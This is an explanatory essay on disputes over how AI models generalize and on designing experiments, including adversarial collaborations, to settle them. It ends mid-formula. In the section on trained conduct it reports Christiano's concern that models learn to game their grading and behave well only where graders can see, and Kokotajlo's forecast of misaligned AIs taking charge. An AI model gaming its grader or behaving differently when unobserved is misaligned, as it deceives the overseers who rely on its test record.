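# Designing experiments to settle expert disagreements about AI generalization

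## What experts disagree about when they disagree about AI generalization

In machine learning, generalization means performing well, or behaving in a given way, on cases that differ from those in training. It is an issue because most current AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and GPT, learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Its developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. People use the model for tasks its training may never have covered, and experts disagree about how well it performs as those tasks become less like its training.

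Experts also tend to disagree about several things at once. The question "Can AI generalize?" may be about how a model arrives at its answers, whether it can have a new idea, whether practice at mathematics helps it write a business plan, or whether its good conduct during testing will continue in use. People are often hopeful about one of these and gloomy about another.

### Training, testing and contamination

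Training data are the examples from which a system learns. Test data are examples that its developers hold back to check what it learned. *Memorisation versus Generalisation for AI and for Us* (Stella, 2026) uses a picture of a bee to explain why both are needed. A crude training method may leave a neural network with only a link between a few pixels and the word "bee". That link works for just one photograph, so the network does very well on its training data and very badly on the test data. Engineers call this failure overfitting. A network that generalizes has learned to recognize wings, legs and colours, so it can identify bees in photographs outside the training set. A related fault, shortcut learning, occurs when a system relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer, such as a flower in the background.

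The line between memorization and generalization is harder to draw for language models, partly because "memorization" has several definitions. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write code, gives word-for-word reproduction of training text as one prominent definition, and describes generalization as using underlying patterns to produce something new. A model that paraphrases a stored solution falls between the two.

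Test data can also be more or less similar to the training data. If the training photographs all came from one garden, new photographs from that garden are in distribution. Engravings of bees from an old encyclopedia are out of distribution because they come from a different source or kind of case. When a model is trained on much of the public internet, few people outside the company that built it can tell which test questions are in distribution.

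A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example 500 algebra problems and an answer key. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data, and it can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a website posts those 500 problems with solutions, and a developer later collects the site along with millions of others for training data. If the model then scores 95%, that may reflect skill at algebra, memory of the answer key, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

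### Retrieval or procedure

One long-running dispute is over whether a model that gets something right is retrieving and blending stored material or applying a procedure that would work on any input of the same kind. There is good evidence that models do some of each. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes the puzzle that language models can be prompted to recite passages of their training text, yet the same models solve tasks for which they received few or no examples.

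Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, are well-known sceptics about the "reasoning" of language models. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (BLOG@CACM, 2025), Marcus called the force of one critical paper from Apple undeniable, but granted that its argument had a weakness. On the sceptical view, a model can produce right answers without either copying them or having a general method. Its training data includes most of what people have written, so it has seen something similar to almost any question an examiner is likely to think of, and it can blend those similar examples into an answer. It would appear to reason until a question differed greatly from everything in the data. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises a similar worry in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), which cites findings that models often settle on a flawed picture of the world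 that fits the data but misses the underlying structure.

There is a simple counting argument against this. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalled giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas. The model continued the pattern, in effect performing linear regression (fitting a straight line to the numbers), though it had never seen that exact list. He described its performance as "not great". But ten houses, each with one of a thousand possible prices and one of a thousand possible areas, can form 10^60 different lists. A training set can contain only a tiny fraction of them, so something in the model must work on numbers in general, at least roughly.

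The word "roughly" leaves the sceptic's view possible, since a blend of stored cases can also give a passable line. The two camps may also be describing the same mechanism. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* treats memorization as the foundation from which generalization emerges, and *Learned or Memorized?* mentions research in which it looks like a prerequisite. If so, it is more useful to ask how far from the training data a model's method keeps working on a given kind of task than to ask whether the model memorizes or generalizes.

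### Recombination or new ideas

A model could apply known procedures flawlessly and never originate one. Whether models can produce ideas that are not recombinations of existing ones is therefore a separate matter, and Zahavy makes a detailed case that language models cannot. The paper starts from a diagram that Albert Einstein drew in a letter: a thinker jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, and then deduces consequences that can be compared with experience. Which kind of inference performs the jump? Zahavy takes the candidates from the philosopher C. S. Peirce:

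- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Rain wets the street, it rained last night, so the street is wet. It is the only one of the three that guarantees a true conclusion.
- Induction draws the rule out of many cases and results. The street was wet after each of fifty rainy nights, so rain wets streets.
- Abduction begins with a surprising result and infers a case, or a whole new rule, that would explain it. The street is wet this morning, so perhaps it rained.

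Zahavy argues by elimination, using general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, as the test case. Induction needs observations that the old theory gets wrong, and there were hardly any. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, which is why all bodies fall alike. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce, and so no reason to develop a new account of space and time. Deduction cannot supply the axioms it starts from, which leaves abduction. Einstein imagined that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity on the way down, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy holds that Einstein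 made this jump by simulating a bodily experience, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of it because they have only the words. The proposed remedy is a world model, which lets an AI act on a simulated environment and see what follows.

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and could perhaps have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. The model might even notice that Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism conflict with Newton's absolute time, much as it notices a bug in code, though finding a fault is easier than fixing it. Zahavy also grants that the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark, where a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, already require an abductive leap. The remaining, narrower claim is that founding a new physical theory takes a physical imagination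 that text does not provide. The evidence for this claim is one historical case, and largely one physicist's recollection of his own thinking. Zahavy limits the proposal about simulation to the physical sciences.

The rival view, which Zahavy attributes to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is that discovery is compression, the search for a short program that explains many observations. On that view, discovery requires no extra faculty that a system could lack. A theory that treats gravity and inertia as one thing is a shorter description of the world, and a good enough compressor should find it. Zahavy replies that the theory became simple only at the end. The equations abandoned along the way were each more complicated than Newton's, and a compressor would more likely have added the planet Vulcan to Newton's theory. That seems right for a system that accepts only small improvements,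 but it is less clear for one that searches widely before settling on a theory.

The same dispute has become more empirical in mathematics, where AI systems have proved important open conjectures in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing in August, did not think this settled much. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he argues that a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still be useless without a sense of what to prove, because the statements that fit on one printed line outnumber the particles in the observable universe. Inventing a new field, as the founders of probability theory did, is a further step. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do either, but also little evidence that it can't, as nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) responds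 that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without either ability, by persistently connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. If so, recombining existing ideas can achieve much more than the phrase "mere recombination" suggests.

### From checkable work to uncheckable work

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. This is easy in mathematics and code, where proof checkers and tests can grade the answers. Planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel has no comparable check. So it matters a great deal whether the skill a model gains on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked this way.

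Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, questions whether AI that learns like a human is near. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. A human-like learner would pick up these skills on the job, so the environments are worth building only if such a learner is not near. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Ord's point about mathematical questions also applies here. Models get no reward for asking good ones, so they would have to gain that skill from training on other tasks.

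Amodei thinks broad training produces the carry-over. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on a narrow body of fiction, and getting better at fiction did little to improve its performance on other kinds of text. Generalization appeared with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide range of web text. He told Patel that reinforcement learning is following the same path as it expands from contest mathematics to code to many other tasks, and that substantial transfer to uncheckable work is already visible. He gave a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and said his one fundamental doubt was about uncheckable tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, takes a middle position in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He argues that models have to be trained on tasks that can be checked, but that what they learn often works outside the trained range,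 though less well.

People in this exchange mix up two claims. One is that a model which practises algebra becomes better at, say, legal advice. The other is that a training method engineers developed on algebra also works when they apply it to legal advice. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple coding, and that these models are now useful in many domains. This is good evidence that the method transfers but weaker evidence that the skill does, because the developers may have trained the models on the other domains as well. The same discussion includes an objection from Cindy Wu, a commenter on the earlier essay, that somebody has to define a metric before a system can improve on it, and that most of the work is turning a fuzzy aim into a target that resists gaming.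 Patel describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve prize problems but cannot edit his videos.

### From trained conduct to conduct elsewhere

The last dispute is about what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. Developers can train honesty or restraint only in situations they have thought of. A model that admits its mistakes in a short chat may or may not admit them after three days of unsupervised work on a company's servers.

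Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is among the pessimists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that he gives a 50% chance of a disastrous end if development continues at full speed, and that he wants a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. According to Forbes Australia (November 2026), in "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...", his reason is that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and models are learning to game the grading. A good record under supervision does little to dispel this worry, because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave alike wherever the grader can see.

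Others give more weight to how models behave today. Models already work in many settings that no developer foresaw, and they mostly behave decently there, as one would expect if training had instilled a general disposition and not a list of separate habits. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes a disagreement on this question between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects misaligned AIs to be in charge within a few years unless the companies slow down substantially, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, whom the host introduced as expecting no such catastrophe. One crux was how much the fact that current AIs seem "pretty nice" tells us about far more powerful successors. Kokotajlo expects ability to spread quickly while good behaviour lags behind, and he sees danger in that combination, which is why conduct needs its own heading.

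### One score, two readings

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Predicting the shape from the chain was a hard scientific problem for decades, and a long-running competition called CASP tests methods for doing it. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* reports that a recent benchmark recreated the conditions of the early competitions, and that general-purpose frontier models beat the best automated methods of that time. Many commentators took this as a sign that general models were making specialised ones such as AlphaFold obsolete. Ouyang concludes the opposite, because recent models appear to have trained on large amounts of biological data, and a model that remembers published structures, or close relatives of them, would also do well.

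A model with real skill at folding would get a high score, and so would a model with a good memory. Both sides could therefore have predicted the result, and both can reasonably cite it as support. A higher score next year would not settle their disagreement.

It would change their forecasts, however. Someone who attributes the score to skill will expect models to master the next unfamiliar science soon, while someone who attributes it to recall will expect progress only where the data already exist. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Erdil puts it at about 20% and gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. Disagreement about generalization explains only part of that gap. Erdil told Patel that the main difference was how much AI could speed up AI research with a fixed amount of computing power. But the answer to that question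 depends partly on how models generalize. Patel moved from expecting superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030, largely because of the results in mathematics. Patel reasoned that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and that its results are easy to check. If that is right, models need neither Zahavy's jump nor much transfer to work that can't be checked before progress accelerates. Someone who thinks good AI research depends on judgement that nobody can score, as Wu's objection suggests, can accept all the mathematical results and still keep the longer forecast.

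## How to turn a vague dispute into opposed predictions

The protein-folding score could not settle the argument about skill and recall because people on both sides would have expected it. They need a discriminating experiment, one where the two sides assign clearly different probabilities to the possible results. Philosophers and statisticians have worked on designing such experiments for about four centuries, and they still disagree about how much these experiments can show.

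### Crucial experiments and Duhem's objection

Francis Bacon compared a decisive experiment to the signpost at a fork in the road. Platt (1964) retells one of Bacon's proposals in *Strong Inference*. Some people held that bodies are heavy by nature, while others held that the earth attracts them, in which case the pull should weaken with height. Bacon proposed carrying two clocks up a tall steeple, one driven by weights and the other by a spring. If the clock with the weights slowed down, attraction would be the cause of weight.

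Bacon was right about attraction, but his experiment would not have shown it. Gravity at the top of a 100-metre steeple is weaker by about three parts in 100,000, which no clock of the time could have detected. He would have seen no difference and might have concluded that weight is inherent. His test depended on the auxiliary assumption that the clocks were accurate enough. An auxiliary assumption is something other than the disputed claim that must be true for the test to bear on that claim.

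The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that every test in physics has this weakness. His best-known example is about light. Newton thought light was a stream of particles, and his optics implied that it travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied that it travels more slowly. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror and found that light was slower in water, and many people concluded that the particle theory was wrong.

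Duhem objected that Newton's prediction depended on assumptions about how water attracts particles, as well as on the claim that light consists of particles. Foucault had therefore shown only that the claim or at least one of the assumptions was wrong. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with the experiment if they had cared to. He also objected that refuting particles does not prove that light is waves in an ether, because the true theory may be one that nobody has listed. After Foucault's experiment, James Clerk Maxwell proposed another theory, in which light is an electrical disturbance.

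A language model's failure on a set of logic puzzles is similarly ambiguous. The model may be unable to reason, or the instructions may have been confusing or the answer key wrong. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares this to a student who fails a problem in mental arithmetic but solves it at once with pen and paper. It also describes work by Hu and Frank showing that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical often measures its knowledge less accurately than checking which of two nearly identical sentences it rates as more probable.

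Duhem showed that you can always rescue a hypothesis by giving up another assumption, but he didn't show that doing so is always reasonable. He said that a physicist's conclusion is only as sound as their confidence in the other assumptions. That suggests putting a number on the confidence, which he didn't do.

### Strong inference

The biophysicist John Platt argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were moving much faster than other fields because their scientists routinely used a method that others used only occasionally. They devised several hypotheses, designed an experiment whose outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, ran it cleanly, and repeated the process on the hypotheses that remained. For example, after Watson and Crick proposed the double helix, biologists asked whether the two strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Meselson and Stahl labelled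 the strands with isotopes and found that they separate.

Platt recommended asking what experiment could disprove any given theory, and what hypothesis any given experiment could disprove. He tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about a chemistry professor who explained why a certain bond was longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that, according to the table, it was shorter, the professor replied that this was easy to understand too. An explanation that fits either result makes no prediction, and much of the talk about whether AI "really understands" has this problem.

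He also borrowed an idea from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who noticed that people with a single hypothesis grow fond of it and force the facts to fit it. Someone who considers several hypotheses has less reason to defend any one of them. This seems useful for AI experts, many of whom have publicly held one view for years.

Duhem argued that an experiment can exclude only a hypothesis bundled with the assumptions behind the test, whereas Platt wrote as if a good experiment excludes the hypothesis outright. But the practice Platt admired was more careful than his summary of it. In Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner's Cambridge laboratory, the blackboard list under each new result included alternative explanations and things the experimenter might have done wrong, followed by controls to rule them out. That is a workable response to Duhem, though it covers only the errors someone thinks of.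 *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* notes that Platt has also been severely criticized for idealizing his favourite fields and for his history and philosophy of science.

A bigger difficulty here is that views about AI generalization seldom rule out any result. A sceptic will say that a model probably won't solve a new kind of problem, not that it can't. The experiment then has to change how likely each hypothesis is instead of excluding one.

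### Likelihood ratios and expected information

Suppose two views disagree about whether a model has learned a general method. View A gives the model an 80% chance of passing a certain test, and view B gives it 20%. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under one view divided by its probability under the other:

likelihood ratio = P(result | A) / P(result | B)

For a pass this is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. For a fail it is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then tells us how to revise our opinion:

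P(A | result) / P(B | result) = likelihood ratio × P(A) / P(B)

If you start out undecided, your odds are 1 to 1. A pass makes them 4 to 1, so you should then give view A a probability of 80%. A fail should lower it to 20%. Someone who starts at 5% for view A should rise to about 17% after a pass. One good test may therefore not produce agreement, but it should move both people in the same direction. When the ratio is 1, nobody should change their estimate. *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance* states that if two models predict data equally well, the data cannot discriminate between them.

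The ratio describes a result after it arrives. To choose between experiments we need to know what each is likely to teach us before we run it. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure derived from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It begins with entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a set of probabilities. A person undecided between two views has one bit of uncertainty, and a person who is certain has none. The expected information gain is the average drop in entropy from before the experiment to after it. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give several equivalent formulas, and for a choice between views one of them becomes:

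expected information gain = Σ P(view) × P(result | view) × log₂ [P(result | view) / P(result)]

The sum has one term for each combination of view and result. With even odds, the overall chance of a pass is 50%. View A with a pass contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.27. View A with a fail contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −0.13. View B contributes the same two amounts, so the total is about 0.28 bits. An 80/20 test should therefore remove only a little over a quarter of an undecided person's one bit of uncertainty.

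Expected information gain can be justified in several ways. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) says that José Bernardo gave a decision-theoretic justification in 1979, which Lindley's original rationale was not. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains the measure in terms of forecasting. If we score forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, the expected information gain is the amount by which an experiment should improve their average score. Value-of-information scores for forecasting questions rest on a similar idea. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, connects the measure to the likelihood ratio by showing that, under a minimal set of requirements, the information in an experiment amounts to how much its likelihood ratios vary. In a worthless experiment, the ratio is 1 whatever the result.

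The measure depends on how confident you already are. Someone 95% sure of view A should expect only about 0.06 bits of information from the same test, and so should someone 95% sure of view B. The people most confident in their view therefore have the least reason, by their own estimates, to fund the experiment. Calculating the measure from even odds is a fairer way to choose a design that both sides will use.

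### Putting numbers on Duhem's objection

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the test is faulty and its result is a coin toss. The chance of a pass becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% under view A and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 29% under view B. The likelihood ratio for a pass falls from 4 to about 2.4, so a pass should move an undecided person to 71% confidence in view A instead of 80%. The expected information from the test falls by more than half, from 0.28 bits to about 0.13.

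Real faults usually bias the result in one direction. Whichever view is right, a model may pass if the answers have leaked into the training data, or fail if the prompt is unusable. The table gives the figures for an undecided person, with the same 30% chance of a fault.

| Possible fault | Chance of a pass under A | Chance of a pass under B | Belief in A after a pass | Belief in A after a fail | Expected information |
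|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Result is a coin toss | 71% | 29% | 71% | 29% | 0.13 bits |
| Model always passes (leaked answers) | 86% | 44% | 66% | 20% | 0.15 bits |
| Model always fails (unusable prompt) | 56% | 14% | 80% | 34% | 0.15 bits |

If the test questions might have leaked into the training data, a pass is weaker evidence that the model can generalize, but a failure is no less informative. A possibly poor prompt weakens only the evidence from a failure.

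Adding more questions does not help if they all share the same fault. Suppose there is a 30% chance that every question leaked. One pass then favours view A by about 2 to 1, but ten passes in a row favour it by only 1.25 to 1. Even if view A is right, ten straight passes on a sound test would happen only about 11% of the time, so a perfect record is mostly evidence of a leak.

By the same arithmetic, two reasonable people can draw opposite lessons from one failure. Suppose both start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the prompt is unusable. After a fail, the person who was 95% sure of view A should raise that chance to about 65%, while the person who gave view A only 5% should raise it to about 36%. The first now mostly blames the test, and the second mostly blames the model. They can avoid this by checking the prompt separately before they see the result.

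This handles Duhem's first objection reasonably well, provided people can assign rough probabilities to the faults. It doesn't address his second, because you can't assign a probability to a theory you haven't thought of.

### Severe testing

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has raised that second problem most forcefully. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2026) holds that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and, with high probability, would have done worse on the test if it were false. She calls this probability the severity of the test and argues that a test with very low severity can still produce a high likelihood ratio.

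She uses an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, to argue against them. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim by an infinite ratio. But nobody has checked whether the true figure is 30% or 60%, so the favoured claim may still be a bad one.

Our example has the same flaw. If view B were the only way for view A to be wrong, the sound test would catch the error 80% of the time. But suppose we add view C, that the model has memorized these particular questions and has a 95% chance of passing, and start with equal belief in all three views. After a pass, view A rises from 33% to just 41%, view B falls to 10%, and view C rises to 49%. The ratio of A to B is still 4, but reporting only that ratio would be misleading because it leaves out view C, which is now the most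 likely.

Van Dongen and colleagues use the swan to argue that no test is severe in the abstract. One white swan is enough to choose between "90% are white" and "all are black", but it does little to distinguish "90% are white" from "fewer than 80% are white". On their account, a theory's specific predictions make a test severe and raise the evidence one can expect from the experiment. They borrow an illustration from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one forecaster predicts rain in Turin on three days next month and another names the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has 4,060 possible sets of three days, so the second forecaster's success would be much more impressive.

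Mayo also objects to selective reporting. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts and reports only one that worked. If each prompt independently has a 20% chance of working under view B, at least one will work 89% of the time. Under view A at least one is almost certain to work, so the correct likelihood ratio is about 1.1, not 4. Bayesians would agree if they knew about the other nine prompts. They disagree with Mayo about optional stopping, where a researcher keeps adding questions until the total looks good and then reports all of them. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the likelihood ratio is the same whatever the stopping rule. Mayo objects that a method that would often mislead us provides weaker evidence, even when the numbers are the same.

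Experts planning a joint test can avoid this issue by fixing the number of questions in advance. Mayo's point about missing rival hypotheses matters more to them, since it is nearly always plausible that the model saw something similar in training. The likelihood ratio is the right tool for shifting confidence between views that have been stated, and severity is a reason to keep asking what else would have produced a pass.

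### A procedure

These arguments lead to a fairly short procedure.

1. **State both claims about the same thing.** Name the model or class of models, the kind of task and the conditions. Ask each side Platt's question about what would disprove its claim. If someone has no answer, there is nothing to test yet.
2. **Find a case where the claims predict different results.** The obvious test is often a poor one. In *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments*, simulations of simple hand-made designs often credited a simple model of learning with data that a more complex one had produced, because both fitted. Designs optimized by computer were less tidy but separated the models better. There is also a circularity, which *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets* describes: the best design usually depends on which model is true. A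 design that works tolerably well under either view is a sensible compromise.
3. **List the auxiliary assumptions.** Include what could produce a false pass as well as a false fail. *Position* (2025) collects evidence that language models' answers change when someone rephrases a question, alters its format or reorders the options, so "the wording doesn't matter" belongs on most lists.
4. **Add a control for each assumption.** A control need not repair a fault to be useful. In the coin-toss example, a check that merely reveals whether the test is broken raises the expected information from 0.13 to 0.19 bits. Fixing the fault restores the full 0.28.
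5. **Fix the measure and the threshold.** Decide how many questions there will be, who grades them, what score counts as a pass and when to stop.
6. **Have both sides write down probabilities and intended updates.** Each should give the chance of every result under its own view and say how far that result would move it. The two sets of numbers should agree with Bayes' rule. In particular, nobody can coherently plan to gain confidence after a pass and lose none after a fail. A large mismatch probably means that someone doubts an assumption that isn't on the list, or that the test isn't about what they really disagree on.
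7. **Rehearse, then run.** *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends simulating the rival theories under the chosen design first. If you can't tell from simulated results which theory produced them, the real results won't help either.

The method depends on the numbers people supply. Rainforth and colleagues warn that it works only as well as the assumed model matches reality, and that simpler rules of thumb can do better when nobody can build an accurate model. For disputes about AI, I would use the 0.28 bits to compare designs, not as a measurement. Deciding how much a view about one test should affect a forecast about the next decade is a separate step.

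### "Models only interpolate"

Sceptics often say that neural networks only interpolate, meaning they fill in between training examples and can't go beyond them. Whether anyone can test this depends on what "between" means. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) notes that people often use the word "extrapolation" but rarely define it.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used a standard geometric definition. Each training example is a point, and the convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. On a flat page, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. A new example inside the hull is interpolation, and one outside is extrapolation. With many dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional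 ball, their theorem implies that it would take roughly 11 trillion training examples for a new point to be likely to fall inside, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Under this definition, the sceptics' claim is false for every network, including one that answers at random, so no test score could count for or against it.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, reached the opposite conclusion about two of the same image collections. He took the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer and trained a second network to compress them. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to keep the accuracy about the same, and most test images fell inside the hull in that compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make points appear to be inside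 the hull when they aren't. Every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but popular methods for projecting high-dimensional cubes into two dimensions don't preserve this property. The two papers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call the result interpolation, because they chose different coordinates.

A looser reading of "interpolation" is worse. If a model solves a strange problem and the sceptic replies that the problem must have been close to the training data in some sense, "interpolation" has come to mean "whatever the model gets right". Duhem discusses a similar move in physics. If a falling body doesn't accelerate uniformly, one can always say that it wasn't falling freely, but this turns the law of free fall into a definition.

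Two other readings of "extrapolation" do yield tests. The first is based on range, as in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, which counts an input as extrapolation when any of its measurements falls outside the range seen in training. You can train a model to add numbers of up to ten digits, then test it on twenty-digit numbers. The second is based on distance from the training data. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image in one collection was outside the convex hull of the training set, but not very far outside. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did, and that the pattern was stronger in better models. He studied only simple image classifiers, so this may not hold for large language models. Still, a sceptic can use it to predict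 that accuracy will fall as problems get farther from the training data, while someone who thinks the model has learned a general procedure should expect accuracy to stay roughly level.

Distant problems may also be harder, in which case both sides would expect accuracy to fall. Training a second copy of the model with the distant problems included is a good control. If that copy also does badly on them, difficulty is the likely explanation. The sides also have to agree on a measure of distance before training begins, since otherwise the loser can propose another one. They might then define a pass as the first copy reaching at least nine tenths of the second copy's accuracy on the distant problems. If the procedure camp gives a pass an 80% chance and the interpolation camp gives it 20%, the test is the same as the one worked out above. If the interpolation camp won't go below 60%, a pass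 has a ratio of only 1.3 and the experiment would yield about 0.03 bits. It is better to learn this before paying for two training runs.

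## What happens when disagreeing experts look for cruxes together

The procedure above assumes that opponents will meet and commit to numbers. They do roughly that in an adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral umpire, and agree beforehand which results should change which side's view. Some of these projects search for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute.

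### A precedent from consciousness research

Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central role. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. The Cogitate consortium brought supporters of both theories together with neutral researchers. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group agreed on predictions and pass marks and pre-registered them, recording them publicly before collecting the data. Neutral teams then showed 256 people pictures and letters, each for up to a second and a half, while measuring their brain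 activity.

The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as the picture was visible. Activity in those areas lasted that long, but they didn't stay synchronized.

According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the same data. Weak instruments can't easily explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared. But Ferrante and colleagues had warned that they could test only where each theory places consciousness in the brain, so a theorist could revise the location and keep the mathematical core. Duhem's objection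 therefore still applies, even with agreed pass marks.

Joint design also has a drawback. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which came out of another adversarial collaboration, explains that if every theory must make a prediction about a test, the test can end up peripheral to all of them. Some theories then need extra assumptions to predict anything, and their supporters have little confidence in those predictions.

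*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". One of these scholars had learned in which cases their opponent's intuition held and in which cases their own did. That would be a good result in a dispute about generalization, where each side may be right about different tasks.

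### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. Some readers objected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk, so FRI ran a smaller and more intensive exchange in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

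FRI recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years. Open Philanthropy funded the project and recommended some of the participants in this second group.

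Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes, usually ones that would be settled by 2030. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and developed four questions for forecasts that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

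The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but not mainly because of the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to react. Only one participant cited something like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

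Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone can repeat an argument without weighing it properly, but another round of explanation probably wouldn't have helped much.

### How FRI scored a crux

FRI gave each question two scores. Value of information is about one person, and it is the expected information gain from the previous section applied to a forecast:

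value of information = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

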